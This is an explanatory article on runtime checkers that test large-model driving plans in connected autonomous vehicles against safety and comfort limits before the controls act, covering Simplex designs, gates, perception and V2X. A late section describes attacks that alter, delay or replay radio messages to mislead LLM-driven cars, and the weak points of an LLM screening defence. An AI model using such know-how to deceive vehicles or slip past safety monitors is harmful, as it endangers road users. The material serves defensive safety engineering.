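# Runtime safety and comfort checks on the driving plans of large models in connected autonomous vehicles

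## Where the checker sits between the model and the controls

An automated car turns sensor readings into movement through a chain of programs. Since about 2023, research groups have been adding three kinds of large model to that chain: large language models; vision-language models, which take in camera images as well as text; and vision-language-action models, which output driving actions. A large model can choose a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, or draw the path for the next few seconds, and it sometimes chooses wrongly. A runtime checker is a separate component that tests each proposal against safety and comfort limits before the car acts on it.

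### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose the ego vehicle (the car that the system is driving) is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road. Another car is 40 m ahead of its front bumper in the same lane, travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The large model's proposed plan keeps the ego vehicle at its current speed.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the loop of steps before and after a driving plan is proposed. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene, and satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the ego vehicle on a map. Perception software reduces the recordings to a list of objects, for example one car 40 m away moving at 15 m/s. Prediction software estimates where that car will go. The planner, in this case the large model,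 then produces a plan, which can be a named manoeuvre like "hold speed", a set of controller settings, a short program or a trajectory (a sequence of future positions with times).

The checker receives the plan, the ego vehicle's state and the tracked objects, then accepts or rejects the plan. An accepted plan goes to the controller, which computes steering, throttle and brake commands for the actuators. If the checker rejects the plan, the car executes a simpler fallback plan, which often amounts to braking. The loop then repeats with fresh readings.

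Large models enter this loop at different points. *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the model read the output of a separate perception system as text, such as a statement that a vehicle ahead is travelling at 38 km/h. Other systems in the paper's survey feed camera images directly into the model, which returns a trajectory. A checker in such a car needs another source for its list of objects.

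In a connected vehicle, the model need not be in the car. Cui and colleagues tested a system named Talk2Drive on a 2019 Lexus, with a human in the driver's seat ready to take over. The system sent the passenger's spoken request over a 4G link to GPT-4 in the cloud, along with weather, map and traffic data from online services. GPT-4 sent back code that changed the target speed and a few settings of the path-following software, which drove the car. The response took roughly 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 24 to 36 m. The team considers that delay acceptable for a request to drive more gently but not for emergency braking. The figures apply to models of GPT-4's generation, from 2023, on that kind of link, but the delay is still a reason to put the checker on board, where the plan is received, because the scene has changed by the time the plan arrives. The alternative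 is to run the model in the car, as in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), which removes the radio link but leaves the model with the limited resources of the vehicle's own computer.

The other addition is V2X, which is radio messages from nearby vehicles, roadside equipment or the cloud. For example, the car ahead could report its speed, which the ego vehicle would otherwise have to estimate. These messages can improve both the plan and the check on it if they are correct and arrive in time.

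### Why a plausible plan can still be wrong

A large model produces the output that its training makes likely, which may not match the actual road. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, uses the term "silent failure" for one possible result, in which the system keeps running without an error message while acting on a false picture of the world. A sensor may have drifted, or an obstacle may block the view. The model may also treat a path or a surface as usable when it is not, a fault known as a hallucinated affordance.

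Or works through a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 m/s. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

to stop. If a stack of goods hides part of the aisle and only 0.8 m of floor is reliably clear, the command to drive on should fail, however sensible the route looks. A filter on the wording of the instruction will not catch the fault, because there is nothing harmful in an order to fetch a pallet. The robot's low-level controller may let the command through as well if it works from the same outdated map. A checker in a car has the same weakness whenever it takes its facts from the source that misled the model.

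Plans can also be physically infeasible, because a language model can name a manoeuvre without computing whether the tyres and brakes can carry it out. *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a verifier that checks for this. After the model picks a lane, an optimiser searches for control inputs that respect the car's dynamics and keep a safe distance. If it finds none, the proposal is rejected and the model must choose again. The simulated car had no collisions in 1,500 control steps, which covered a little over 300 decisions by the model. This was a short test. Even if the decisions were independent, 300 without a crash would be compatible with a crash rate of about one per hundred decisions. The paper criticises its comparison system for using a safety rule that ignored vehicle dynamics, so a badly chosen check can repeat the planner's mistake.

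Cui and colleagues cite tests of DiLu, a system from the GPT-4 period, in which a model without worked examples typically lasted fewer than five steps in a highway simulator. This early evidence against language models as drivers is dated, and newer models may do far better. But according to Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the case for a checker does not depend on such results. They note that information, such as how uncertain a detection was, gets lost or altered at each boundary between sensing, reasoning and action, so a high benchmark score for the model does not establish that the vehicle as a whole behaves correctly. This argument about design would apply to a much better model too, but they do not support it with crash data.

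### The Simplex design and the doer/checker split

Engineers put guards around software they could not verify long before large models existed. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe Simplex, a design to help factories that were afraid to update their control software because a faulty new version might stop the plant. Simplex runs the new software beside a trusted safety unit and routes all of the new software's outside communication through that unit, so the unit can take over. In a demonstration, they let audience members rewrite the program that balanced an upright pendulum, even if the new code had bugs. They report that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

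Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that cannot be verified and a slow, verified one. A short verified routine prevents the fast program from adding or deleting items as it rearranges them, then checks the order of the result in one pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The scheme works because checking whether a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

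Nobody can confirm that a driving plan is the correct one by reading through it. Simplex uses a weaker test, rejecting a command only if it might take the system to a state from which the simple controller could not recover. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should stay within the limits that a second controller, based on the older 747, can handle.

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) define the switching rule using two regions. The safe region contains the states in which no bad outcome, such as a collision, has occurred. The recovery region is a smaller region inside it, containing the states from which the trusted controller can always keep the system safe. The switch to the trusted controller has to happen at the edge of the recovery region. A car approaching a parked lorry at 20 m/s from 5 m away is still in the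 safe region, but no brakes will stop it in time, so a monitor that waited for the edge of the safe region would act too late.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues describe a modern version in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), with a high-performance controller, a safe controller and a safety monitor. They put the neural network in one virtual machine and the safe controller and monitor in another, on the same chip, so that a crash or break-in on the network's side does not spread. Their design can also switch to the safe controller when the network responds late, which matters for a large model whose response time varies. They tested it on a pendulum and a small rover, not on a car in traffic. Zheng and colleagues recommend a Simplex layer of this kind for vehicles with large models. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) draws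 on Simplex for connected vehicles and adds that the monitors can use only the data that the rest of the system exposes through suitable interfaces.

The doer/checker split is closely related to Simplex. The doer computes a plan, and the checker tests every plan before it takes effect. In the simplest form, a failed test shuts off the doer's output. That suits a machine that can safely stop where it is, but a car at speed still needs to be steered, so the structure Salako and Muhammad describe adds a fallback (Doer/Checker/Fallback). Classic Simplex monitors the machine's state and switches between controllers, whereas a doer/checker pair tests individual outputs. Designs for cars tend to combine the two. In either case, the large model belongs on the untrusted side and must not be able to override a rejection, because an override would let its errors reach the wheels.

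A guard of this kind covers only the conditions that its designers wrote down. A working group of the industry initiative The Autonomous (2021) listed collision, instability, lane departure and speeding among the checks that it might specify. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested faults outside such a list by giving a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a forbidden zone. A Simplex monitor that tested only driving safety detected none of these mission faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same share as with no monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its route, the share rose to 73%. The gap in coverage also applies to large models, but the percentages do not, because the faulty commands came from a rule-based planner with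 deliberately inserted errors.

### One formula, used before, during or after the drive

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. Papers on large models in cars use it very often, and many of their systems have no checker.

A runtime checker computes the time to collision (TTC) from a plan before the car executes it, and withholds the plan from the controller if the TTC is too low. Developers can also use TTC during training, by subtracting points whenever it falls below some limit in simulated driving. The model then learns to propose such plans less often, but it can still propose them. Offline evaluation computes the TTC after the drive is over.

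Before execution, Talk2Drive verified that GPT-4's code had a valid format and feasible parameters, so an order to move left from the leftmost lane would fail. It used TTC and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt) only to score the drives afterwards. In the intersection runs where the car did not yield, TTC averaged between 0.89 and 1.04 seconds, under the 1.5 seconds that the team treats as the safe minimum. The runs lost points for this, but only after the car had made its turn. The human drivers who supplied the baseline were also under the minimum, with an average of 1.14 seconds.

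Two simulation studies also apply similar measures after the fact. *LimSim++* (2024) rates comfort, efficiency and safety from trajectories the car has already driven. *KoMA* (2024) gives an action ten points if the TTC afterwards exceeds 3 seconds and none if it is below 1.5. The system then revises low-scoring decisions and stores the corrected versions for later drives, which may improve future decisions but cannot change the action already taken.

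### Missed detections and false alarms

A checker that returns accept or reject can err by accepting an unsafe plan (a missed detection) or rejecting a safe one (a false alarm).

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is unsafe | Missed detection | Correct rejection |
| Plan is safe | Correct acceptance | False alarm |

Jackson and colleagues observe that a monitor can prevent every collision by never letting the car move, or avoid all false alarms by never intervening. Avoiding both errors is harder, as they show with the example of a simple lidar monitor in falling snow. If it brakes when a tenth of the laser points come back from close range, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road, and the monitor will still miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. If it waits for nine tenths, it will miss much larger obstacles. Software that tells snow from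 solid objects would help with both errors, but it would complicate the monitor, which is worth trusting only while it is simple enough to verify. They propose that the main system select signed sensor readings as evidence that its action is safe, so that the monitor only has to check the evidence.

A checker's total error count can also be misleading. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 checks with two false alarms and two missed detections, which makes the checker right 99.992% of the time. But if only 20 of those plans had been unsafe, it would have let through one unsafe plan in ten. Their main result is that when a log records four failures but not their types, even assessors who try to use the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

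It can also be hard to tell afterwards which error occurred. Suppose the checker rejects the proposal to hold 20 m/s behind the slower car, the ego vehicle brakes, and no crash occurs. The braking may have prevented a crash, or the driver ahead may have been about to turn off the road. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened if the ego vehicle had held its speed, and their verdict depends on how they model the other driver.

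## Turning a language model's answer into a testable plan

A check on the car's motion works on numbers, such as the car's position and speed two seconds from now, but a language model returns text. Other software has to turn that text into a trajectory before the check can run, and this translation can add errors that the model did not make.

A language model's answer is usually a named manoeuvre, a set of controller parameters, a program or a list of waypoints (positions that the car should pass through). Of the 31 systems that Cui and colleagues list in the survey part of *LLM4AD*, about half return a trajectory, often with a named action and an explanation, three return code, and four return control signals directly. A checker can handle control signals like controller parameters, by computing the motion that they would cause.

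### Named manoeuvres and controller parameters

A named manoeuvre, such as "change to the left lane", is easy to read but too incomplete for a physical test, because it doesn't specify when the car starts to move over, how long the move takes, what speed the car keeps or which gap it enters. A path generator has to fill in these details from the lane geometry and the car's current speed. For one common smooth path, a sideways shift of distance D in time T has a peak sideways acceleration of 2πD/T². A 3.5 m lane change therefore peaks at 0.9 m/s² if it takes five seconds and at 2.4 m/s² if it takes three. The checker has to test the version that the controller will actually follow, because an abrupt version may fail even if a gentle one passes. Some checkers avoid picking a single version by translating the manoeuvre into a logical formula.

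The model can also name the wrong manoeuvre. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, spoke 30 commands to the open-source version of Talk2Drive, in which the model selects from a set of driving scripts. In one run the speech recogniser returned an empty string for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 selected the script for a lane change to the left. That manoeuvre is valid, so a checker that receives only the script cannot detect that the passenger asked to move right.

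Controller parameters contain no positions, so the checker has to simulate what the car would do with the new values. The simulation requires the path from the car's own planner, the car's current state and a model of the controller. The result depends on the situation as well as the values. For example, if a controller multiplies the speed error by a gain to get its acceleration command, a gain of 1 produces a command of 0.5 m/s² when the car is 0.5 m/s off its target speed, but 5 m/s² when it is 5 m/s off.

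Units are another source of error. *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang et al., 2023) includes a sample Talk2Drive program that sets the velocity to 40 without a unit. The prompt gives speeds in km/h. If a component read the 40 as metres per second, the car would aim for 144 km/h, and a check that compared just the number with a speed limit of 60 km/h would let it through.

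### Programs and waypoints

A program can contain branches and loops, so one program may describe many different drives. The checker therefore has to run it in a simulation of the current scene or work out the worst outcome its commands could cause. In tests with the driving simulator CARLA, Cui and colleagues let the generated code call only a fixed list of driving functions. This limits the commands the program can issue, but its logic can still be wrong.

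Cui and colleagues give an example of a program that the language model generated in their simulator tests. The passenger tells the car to start driving while another car stands still 6.8 m ahead. The program stops the car if a stationary car is less than 5 m away, and otherwise drives off towards the speed limit. The code is valid and calls only existing functions, but at an acceleration of 2 m/s² the ego vehicle would reach the other car after 2.6 seconds, at about 5 m/s. The program checks the distance only once, and the model is too slow to revise the plan at every moment. Cui and colleagues attribute most failures in these tests to this problem.

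LaMPilot-Bench tests programs that drive a simulated car. Programs written by GPT-4 collided in 4.1% of runs when the model had no worked examples, and in 0.9% after people had given feedback on earlier programs. Two rule-based drivers had no collisions, but they ignored the passenger's instructions and completed only 20.4% and 15.3% of the tasks. Cui and colleagues concluded that models of that generation should not directly control safety-critical functions.

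Waypoints are the closest of the four forms to a testable trajectory. *Applications of Large Scale Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes treating planning as a language task in which the model writes out coordinates. The checker still needs the time between points, the origin and direction of the axes, and the size of the car. It can then compute speed from the distance between points, acceleration from the change in speed, and jerk from the change in acceleration.

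Calculating speed, acceleration and jerk from the planned points magnifies small errors in their positions. If the points are 0.5 seconds apart and one is 0.1 m too far along the road, the acceleration calculated at that point is off by 2 × 0.1 / 0.5² = 0.8 m/s², and the jerk by up to 3 × 0.1 / 0.5³ = 2.4 m/s³. Smoothing the path removes these errors but can also flatten a real swerve, so the checker and the controller should use the same smoothed path.

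Some errors are much larger. Cui and colleagues count a waypoint answer as a failure if it is more than 10 m from the recorded drive within the first second. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-11B failed 23.9% of the time and Qwen2-VL-7B 24.0%. Fine-tuning brought both rates below 0.1%, but it raised the failure rate of a third model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 4.1% to 55.3%. These are small models from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The team's own model, ViLaD, can fix the length and punctuation of the answer in advance and fill in only the values. It had no failures in this mode, but a fine-tuned version without the fixed format also had none, so the format may not be the reason.

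### The first gates

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first, especially since the later ones need the output of the earlier ones.

The format gate checks that the software can read the answer and that every required field is present. In tests by Feakins and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to the command "Stop here please" with an apology that it could not assist. A format gate would correctly reject this as a plan, but rejecting it does not stop the car, so a system needs a defined response to unreadable output.

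The permission gate next checks whether the road allows the maneuver. A change to the left requires a lane on the left and markings that allow the crossing. The gate gets these facts from a map or from the cameras, and it also needs the car's current lane as an input. The range gate then compares each number with its limits, for instance the target speed with the speed limit. It can miss bad combinations of values that are acceptable individually.

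The last of these gates asks whether the vehicle can physically follow the path. In a curve of radius r at speed v, the car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, which the tyres have to supply. One of the real-vehicle tests in *LLM4AD* used a turn with a radius of 23.89 m at 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s:

8.33² / 23.89 = 2.9 m/s²

The available acceleration is roughly the grip coefficient of the surface times 9.81 m/s². With typical round values for the coefficient, the same turn has very different speed limits:

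| Surface | Grip coefficient | Available acceleration | Highest speed in this turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 7.8 m/s² | 49 km/h |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 4.9 m/s² | 39 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 25 km/h |

The plan passes on asphalt and fails on snow, so the gate needs an accurate estimate of the surface. It must also account for braking, which uses the same grip as turning. If the car brakes at 4.5 m/s² during this turn, the tyres must provide a total acceleration of √(4.5² + 2.9²) = 5.4 m/s². That is too much for wet asphalt, although the braking and the turning would each pass alone. The gate should also compare the turn's radius with the car's minimum turning radius.

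### Talk2Drive and its two checks

Talk2Drive does not act on code from the cloud that fails its format check. The parameter check tests whether values are permitted and within range. Cui and colleagues gave the example of a target speed above the speed limit, and *LLM4AD* later added the example of an impossible lane change. None of the published examples concerns tyre grip.

The checks have a fairly narrow job because the open-source driving software Autoware plans the path and follows it. The program that the language model generates changes only the target speed and how far ahead the steering aims. Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows* likewise describes the language models in the study as assisting the vehicle's existing features rather than driving it.

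Cui and colleagues tested the system with seven drivers. The highway and junction trials took place at a proving ground in Columbus, Indiana, and the parking trials at a stadium car park in West Lafayette. The drivers gave commands in their own words, from direct orders to hints like "I'm really in a hurry now". They did not know whether they were using Talk2Drive or a comparison system that reacted to keywords. The team recorded TTC, speed variation, acceleration, jerk, the model's response time and the takeover rate (how often the driver intervened).

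The takeover rate fell in every setting. On the highway, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.77 with the keyword system, depending on how direct the commands were, and from 0.07 to 0.31 with Talk2Drive. In a parking test with three drivers, using a stored record of each driver's earlier feedback cut the rate by up to a further 65.2%. However, the team counted a takeover when a driver found the system unsatisfactory, so these figures measure how well the car did what people wanted, not how often it was about to do something unsafe.

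A second set of trials ran a vision-language model with eight billion parameters in the car. The model returned three gains for the speed controller and three weights for the steering controller, taking 1.6 to 2.0 seconds on average to answer. With direct commands, drivers took over in 5.6% of cases, compared with 19.4% under the default settings. In separate lane-change tests, the average time to collision (TTC) was 2.15 seconds, compared with 2.44 seconds under the defaults, so the system matched passengers' wishes better but did not increase the safety margin.

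*LLM4AD* describes the two checks as part of a design that guarantees safety, but it doesn't show how well they work. It reports no trial with deliberately faulty programs and no rate of missed detections or false alarms. It also doesn't report how many programs the checks blocked, so it is unclear whether they stopped any dangerous ones during the trials.

The independent test by Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, does not fill this gap. They ran the code without a vehicle on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. The chosen scripts agreed with a set of keyword rules in 57% to 70% of cases, but the rules are not a standard of correctness, since they prescribe a change to the left lane for "Please speed up". The individual failures are more informative than the percentages. In one run, the speech recogniser transcribed a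 request to leave easily after an event as a Welsh sentence, and GPT-5.2 still selected the exit script. That happened to be the right script, but a format check would also have accepted a wrong one. The test was meant to show that such failures can happen, and its 30 commands are too few to estimate how often they do.

### A model that tunes a predictive controller

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* puts the safeguard inside the controller. A model predictive controller calculates how the car would move over the next moments under different steering and acceleration commands. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost, applies the first step and then starts again. Leaving out the penalty for abrupt commands, the cost at each step is

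q_n × (distance from the path)² + q_v × (speed error)² + q_α × (heading error)²

where the three q values are weights. A high q_n, for example, makes the car stick closely to its path. The controller also has constraints, which are limits that it may not trade away for a lower cost. They include the edges of the track, the highest speed and the highest sideways acceleration.

The language model runs on the car's own computer and works in two stages. It first compares two seconds of driving data with an instruction such as "Drive normally!". If the driving does not match the instruction, the second stage returns new controller parameters. The model takes about five seconds to answer, while the controller keeps running at its usual rate. The controller reapplies the constraints to the car's latest state at every step, which is an advantage over a single check before execution.

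In this design the model can change the constraints as well as the weights, so the constraints are not an independent safeguard. Each parameter has an allowed range, but some of the ranges are wide. The model can reduce the safety margin at the edge of the track from its default of 0.45 to zero, and it can raise the limit on sideways acceleration to 20 m/s², well over twice what a road tyre can supply on dry asphalt. A limit that high would not protect the car, even though the controller would keep to it. The ranges also allow a minimum speed above the maximum speed, which makes the problem unsolvable, and only a hint in the model's prompt advises against this. A stricter design would let the model tighten the constraints but not loosen them.

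In the experiments, bad parameters made the driving worse even though the predictive controller was in place in every run. One simulated task was to make the ride less jerky. With parameters from Phi-3-mini, a small model used without extra training or hints, the average size of the acceleration (root mean square) rose from 1.5 to 11.8 m/s². In another task the run did not finish. Fine-tuning and retrieved hints brought the acceleration down to 0.8 m/s², so much of the problem came from using the model without them. The vehicle was a one-tenth-scale car, and the simulated tasks involved following a track or a speed, not dealing with other road users.

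### Plans that pass every gate

The proposal to hold 20 m/s behind a slower car passes all the gates. "Hold speed" is a known manoeuvre, and it is legal if the speed limit is 80 km/h. The speed is in range, and on a straight road the lateral acceleration, v²/r, is zero. But the car ahead is 40 m away and 5 m/s slower, so the ego vehicle would hit it after eight seconds if neither changed speed.

The same thing happened in the Talk2Drive junction runs where the TTC fell below the team's minimum. The car executed those programs, so they must have passed both checks. The code and target speed were fine, but the other vehicle created a danger that neither published check covers. To reject such a plan, a checker needs the positions and speeds of other road users.

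## What the checker knows about the road: sensors, radio messages and delay

A checker tests a plan against an estimated scene, so it can wrongly accept or reject a plan if its list of objects is wrong, even when its arithmetic is correct. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) points out that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of formulas for minimum distances, does not account for objects that the perception software misses or misidentifies.

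### Errors that the planner and the checker share

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing is standing in the road at night, and the perception software leaves her off its list of objects. A planner that uses this list may plan a path through her. A checker that uses the same list measures the distance from the path to every listed object, finds nothing too close and accepts the plan. Stricter distance limits would not help, because the checker does not have her position.

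A second detector's error rate matters less than how often it misses the same people as the first. Suppose the main perception software misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the checker uses the same list of detected objects, it misses those pedestrians too. With a separate detector that misses one in 100, both would miss only one in 100,000, provided their misses were unrelated. But darkness and rain make people harder for most systems to detect. If the second detector misses half of the people that the first one misses, both miss one in 2,000.

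One remedy is a different kind of sensor, such as lidar, which works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Another is a simpler detector, whose limits engineers can work out in advance. The car can also compare two object lists and treat an object as real if it appears on either. It then misses fewer objects but responds to the false detections from both lists. If each detector reports a nonexistent obstacle once an hour, the car brakes unnecessarily about twice an hour.

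A second program adds less protection if it reads the same camera as the first. *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a small vision-language model with a conventional object detector in the car. The detector locates road users relative to the planned lane, and the model describes how they move and whether there are roadworks. The two can correct each other's mistakes in interpreting the image, but both use the front camera, so mud on its lens could mislead both.

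### A simpler detector beside the learned one

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception. It builds on an earlier system, Perception Simplex, in which the trusted side of the car has its own lidar detector. This detector groups laser points into clusters to detect objects without identifying them. If the learned software has missed an obstacle that matters, the trusted side brakes the car to a full stop.

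The detector follows geometric rules instead of learning from examples, so the team can calculate which obstacles it is certain to find. At a distance x, it will detect any obstacle whose height is at least

kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the detector's settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, a box 0.6 m high is certain to be found from 40 m. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 40 m from √(2 × 4 × 40) = 17.9 m/s, or 64 km/h, if its reaction time is ignored. Above that speed the guarantee would not cover the box, so the formula also sets a speed limit for the car.

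Perception Simplex brakes too often because its detector has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for an obstacle that is safely off to one side. The learned software does estimate the lane boundaries, but safety standards bar a trusted component from using unverifiable output. Synergistic Simplex relaxes this rule by letting the trusted side use the learned lane boundaries to sort obstacles into three zones. The trusted side brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away.

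Bansal and colleagues allow this only for learned outputs that are independent of the obstacle detection being guarded. They exclude any output that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, such as the result of a shared preprocessing step, because one fault there could disable both detectors. They also exclude outputs calculated from the detector's results, since these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover. Lane detection qualifies because it and obstacle detection do not use each other's output.

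The extra information raises the risk of a bad plan when lane detection and learned obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a bad plan, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the trusted detector. The table gives the risk when both functions are faulty, first as a formula and then with all three probabilities set to 0.5 for illustration.

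| Design | Risk when both functions are faulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 75% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 62.5% |

The formal guarantee still holds because it covers only faults in obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues rightly argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway, but a misplaced lane boundary can now also make the trusted side release the throttle when it should brake. Lane and obstacle detection are also only partly independent, since one neural network in the test system produces both outputs from the same sensors. A blinded camera could corrupt both, and the analysis excludes that case by assuming that every sensor works.

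When a plan fails, the trusted side uses a second link to send the planner the violated constraint, such as the position of an obstacle the planner missed, and to request a new plan. It tests the new plan and brakes only if that plan also fails. A large model could receive the position in its next prompt, provided it can answer before the car has to brake.

### How Synergistic Simplex performed

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in CARLA, on a road that was empty except for one parked obstacle. The planner was TransFuser++, which is a learned planner but not a large model. They recorded its commands on a clear road and replayed them with the obstacle in place, so the car drove as if the planner had missed the obstacle. They ran each design ten times per scenario.

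| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane link only) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle beside the lane, so every stop in that scenario was a false alarm. The lane link removed most of these false alarms, but completed runs still took about 15 seconds with either trusted layer, compared with 10.5 seconds without one.

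TransFuser++ cannot accept outside constraints, so the team tested the second link separately in another simulator, nuPlan, with a planner that can. No single system has yet run both links. With the obstacle in its own lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. In those 29, the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the trusted side would brake.

Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence, because a design that crashed in a quarter of such runs would still complete ten without a crash about 6% of the time. The geometric proof provides stronger support, but it assumes that obstacles do not move. It also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, since they leave more room to stop. It does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the lane or a car that pulls out of a side road. The assumption can also cause unnecessary braking behind moving traffic. A vehicle travelling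 at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, so it would have to brake for a car 40 m ahead even if that car were moving at 15 m/s.

### What radio messages can add

V2X messages can reveal what a lorry hides, which a second detector on the same car cannot do. For example, a stationary car in front of the lorry can broadcast its position. A car in the next lane can also send its intended path, so that the checker can test the ego vehicle's plan against that path instead of a guess.

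*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such messages in 32 critical scenarios in CARLA, each with four connected cars driven by GPT-4.1-mini. The cars described the scene and their intentions to one another in ordinary language and also sent their position, speed and heading. The messages raised the average driving score from 34.7 to 55.9 out of 100 and lowered the measure of collisions between vehicles from 1.04 to 0.51.

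These results show that messages can improve the plan, but not that they improve the check on it, because the messages went to the planning model. The simulator also paused the traffic until every model had answered, so slow answers did not affect the driving. On a real road, the scene changes while a message is being sent.

### How a late message changes the required distance

Hoffmann and colleagues deal with late data by giving each item an expiry time. For example, if a distance calculation needs a speed measurement no more than 0.1 seconds old, a monitor checks that one exists and triggers a safety response if not. In their tests, the monitoring used less than 1% of the computer's processing capacity.

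A checker that relies only on an expiry time treats every message within the limit as equally good. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and, according to a message, the car ahead is 60 m away and travelling at 15 m/s. If that car began full braking at 8 m/s² just after sending the message, it is slower and closer by the time the checker uses the data. The table compares the true gap with the distance that RSS requires, assuming that the ego vehicle takes up to half a second to react, accelerates at 2 m/s² until then and brakes at 4 m/s² afterwards.

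| Age of the message | Possible speed of the car ahead | Required distance | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m/s | 51.3 m | 60.0 m |
| 0.2 s | 13.4 m/s | 54.2 m | 58.8 m |
| 1 s | 7 m/s | 62.3 m | 51.0 m |

A checker that treated the one-second-old message as current would compare 60 m with 51.3 m and accept the plan to hold speed, even though the gap would actually be 11 m too short. If the car ahead is only 40 m away, as in the earlier example, the plan fails even with fresh data.

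The checker can correct for a message's age by assuming that the car ahead has braked as hard as possible since the message's timestamp. The message then becomes gradually less useful, and after about 1.9 seconds it provides no useful information about the car's speed, because the car could be standing still. The correction only works if the clocks of both cars agree. It matters most for hidden vehicles, since the ego vehicle's radar can measure a visible car directly.

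### Lost and false messages

When Gao and colleagues dropped messages at random, the driving score fell from 55.9 to 39.6. The measure of collisions between vehicles rose to 1.49, worse than the 1.04 for cars that never communicated. This may be because the models treated a missing message as a sign of an empty road. A checker should not do the same, because links can fail, and pedestrians and many older cars send no messages.

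The score fell the most, to 30.3, when an attacker altered the contents of messages. This was below the result for cars without any radio. In these tests, the false messages mainly reduced how much of their routes the cars completed, from 72% to 43%. The collision measure hardly changed, at 0.55 compared with 0.51.

Gao and colleagues then added three checks, which GPT-4.1 carries out. The first looks for harmful content or malicious intent in a message. The second compares the message with the receiving car's own sensor data, and the third compares it with messages from other cars and with the sender's previous message. Each check gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the system discards the sender's messages if the average is above 2.5. The checks raised the driving score from 30.3 to 51.3 when messages were altered, but only from 42.3 to 46.3 when messages were delayed or repeated.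 A repeated message was true when the sender wrote it, so its content may look normal, and any digital signature on it would still be valid. A trustworthy timestamp would expose it more directly.

The defence is too weak to serve as a safety check on its own. Its best F1 score for identifying malicious senders, a measure that combines missed attackers and false accusations, was 67%. That could mean that it misses one attacker in three and that one accusation in three is wrong. Averaging the ratings can also cancel out a strong warning, because a message that one check rates 5 and the other two rate 1 averages 2.3 and gets through. Since a large model does the screening, it may share weaknesses with the model it protects.

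The most valuable messages report cars that the ego vehicle's own sensors cannot detect, which also makes them the hardest to verify. A cautious checker could let messages add hazards to its list but never remove them. A false "road clear" message would then do no harm, but invented hazards still could. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who resends an old message under several false identities, which creates the appearance of a traffic jam and makes cars brake one after another. To limit the damage, the checker could ease off the throttle for an unconfirmed hazard while there is still room to stop, and brake fully only when waiting any longer would be unsafe.

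### When the model runs in the cloud

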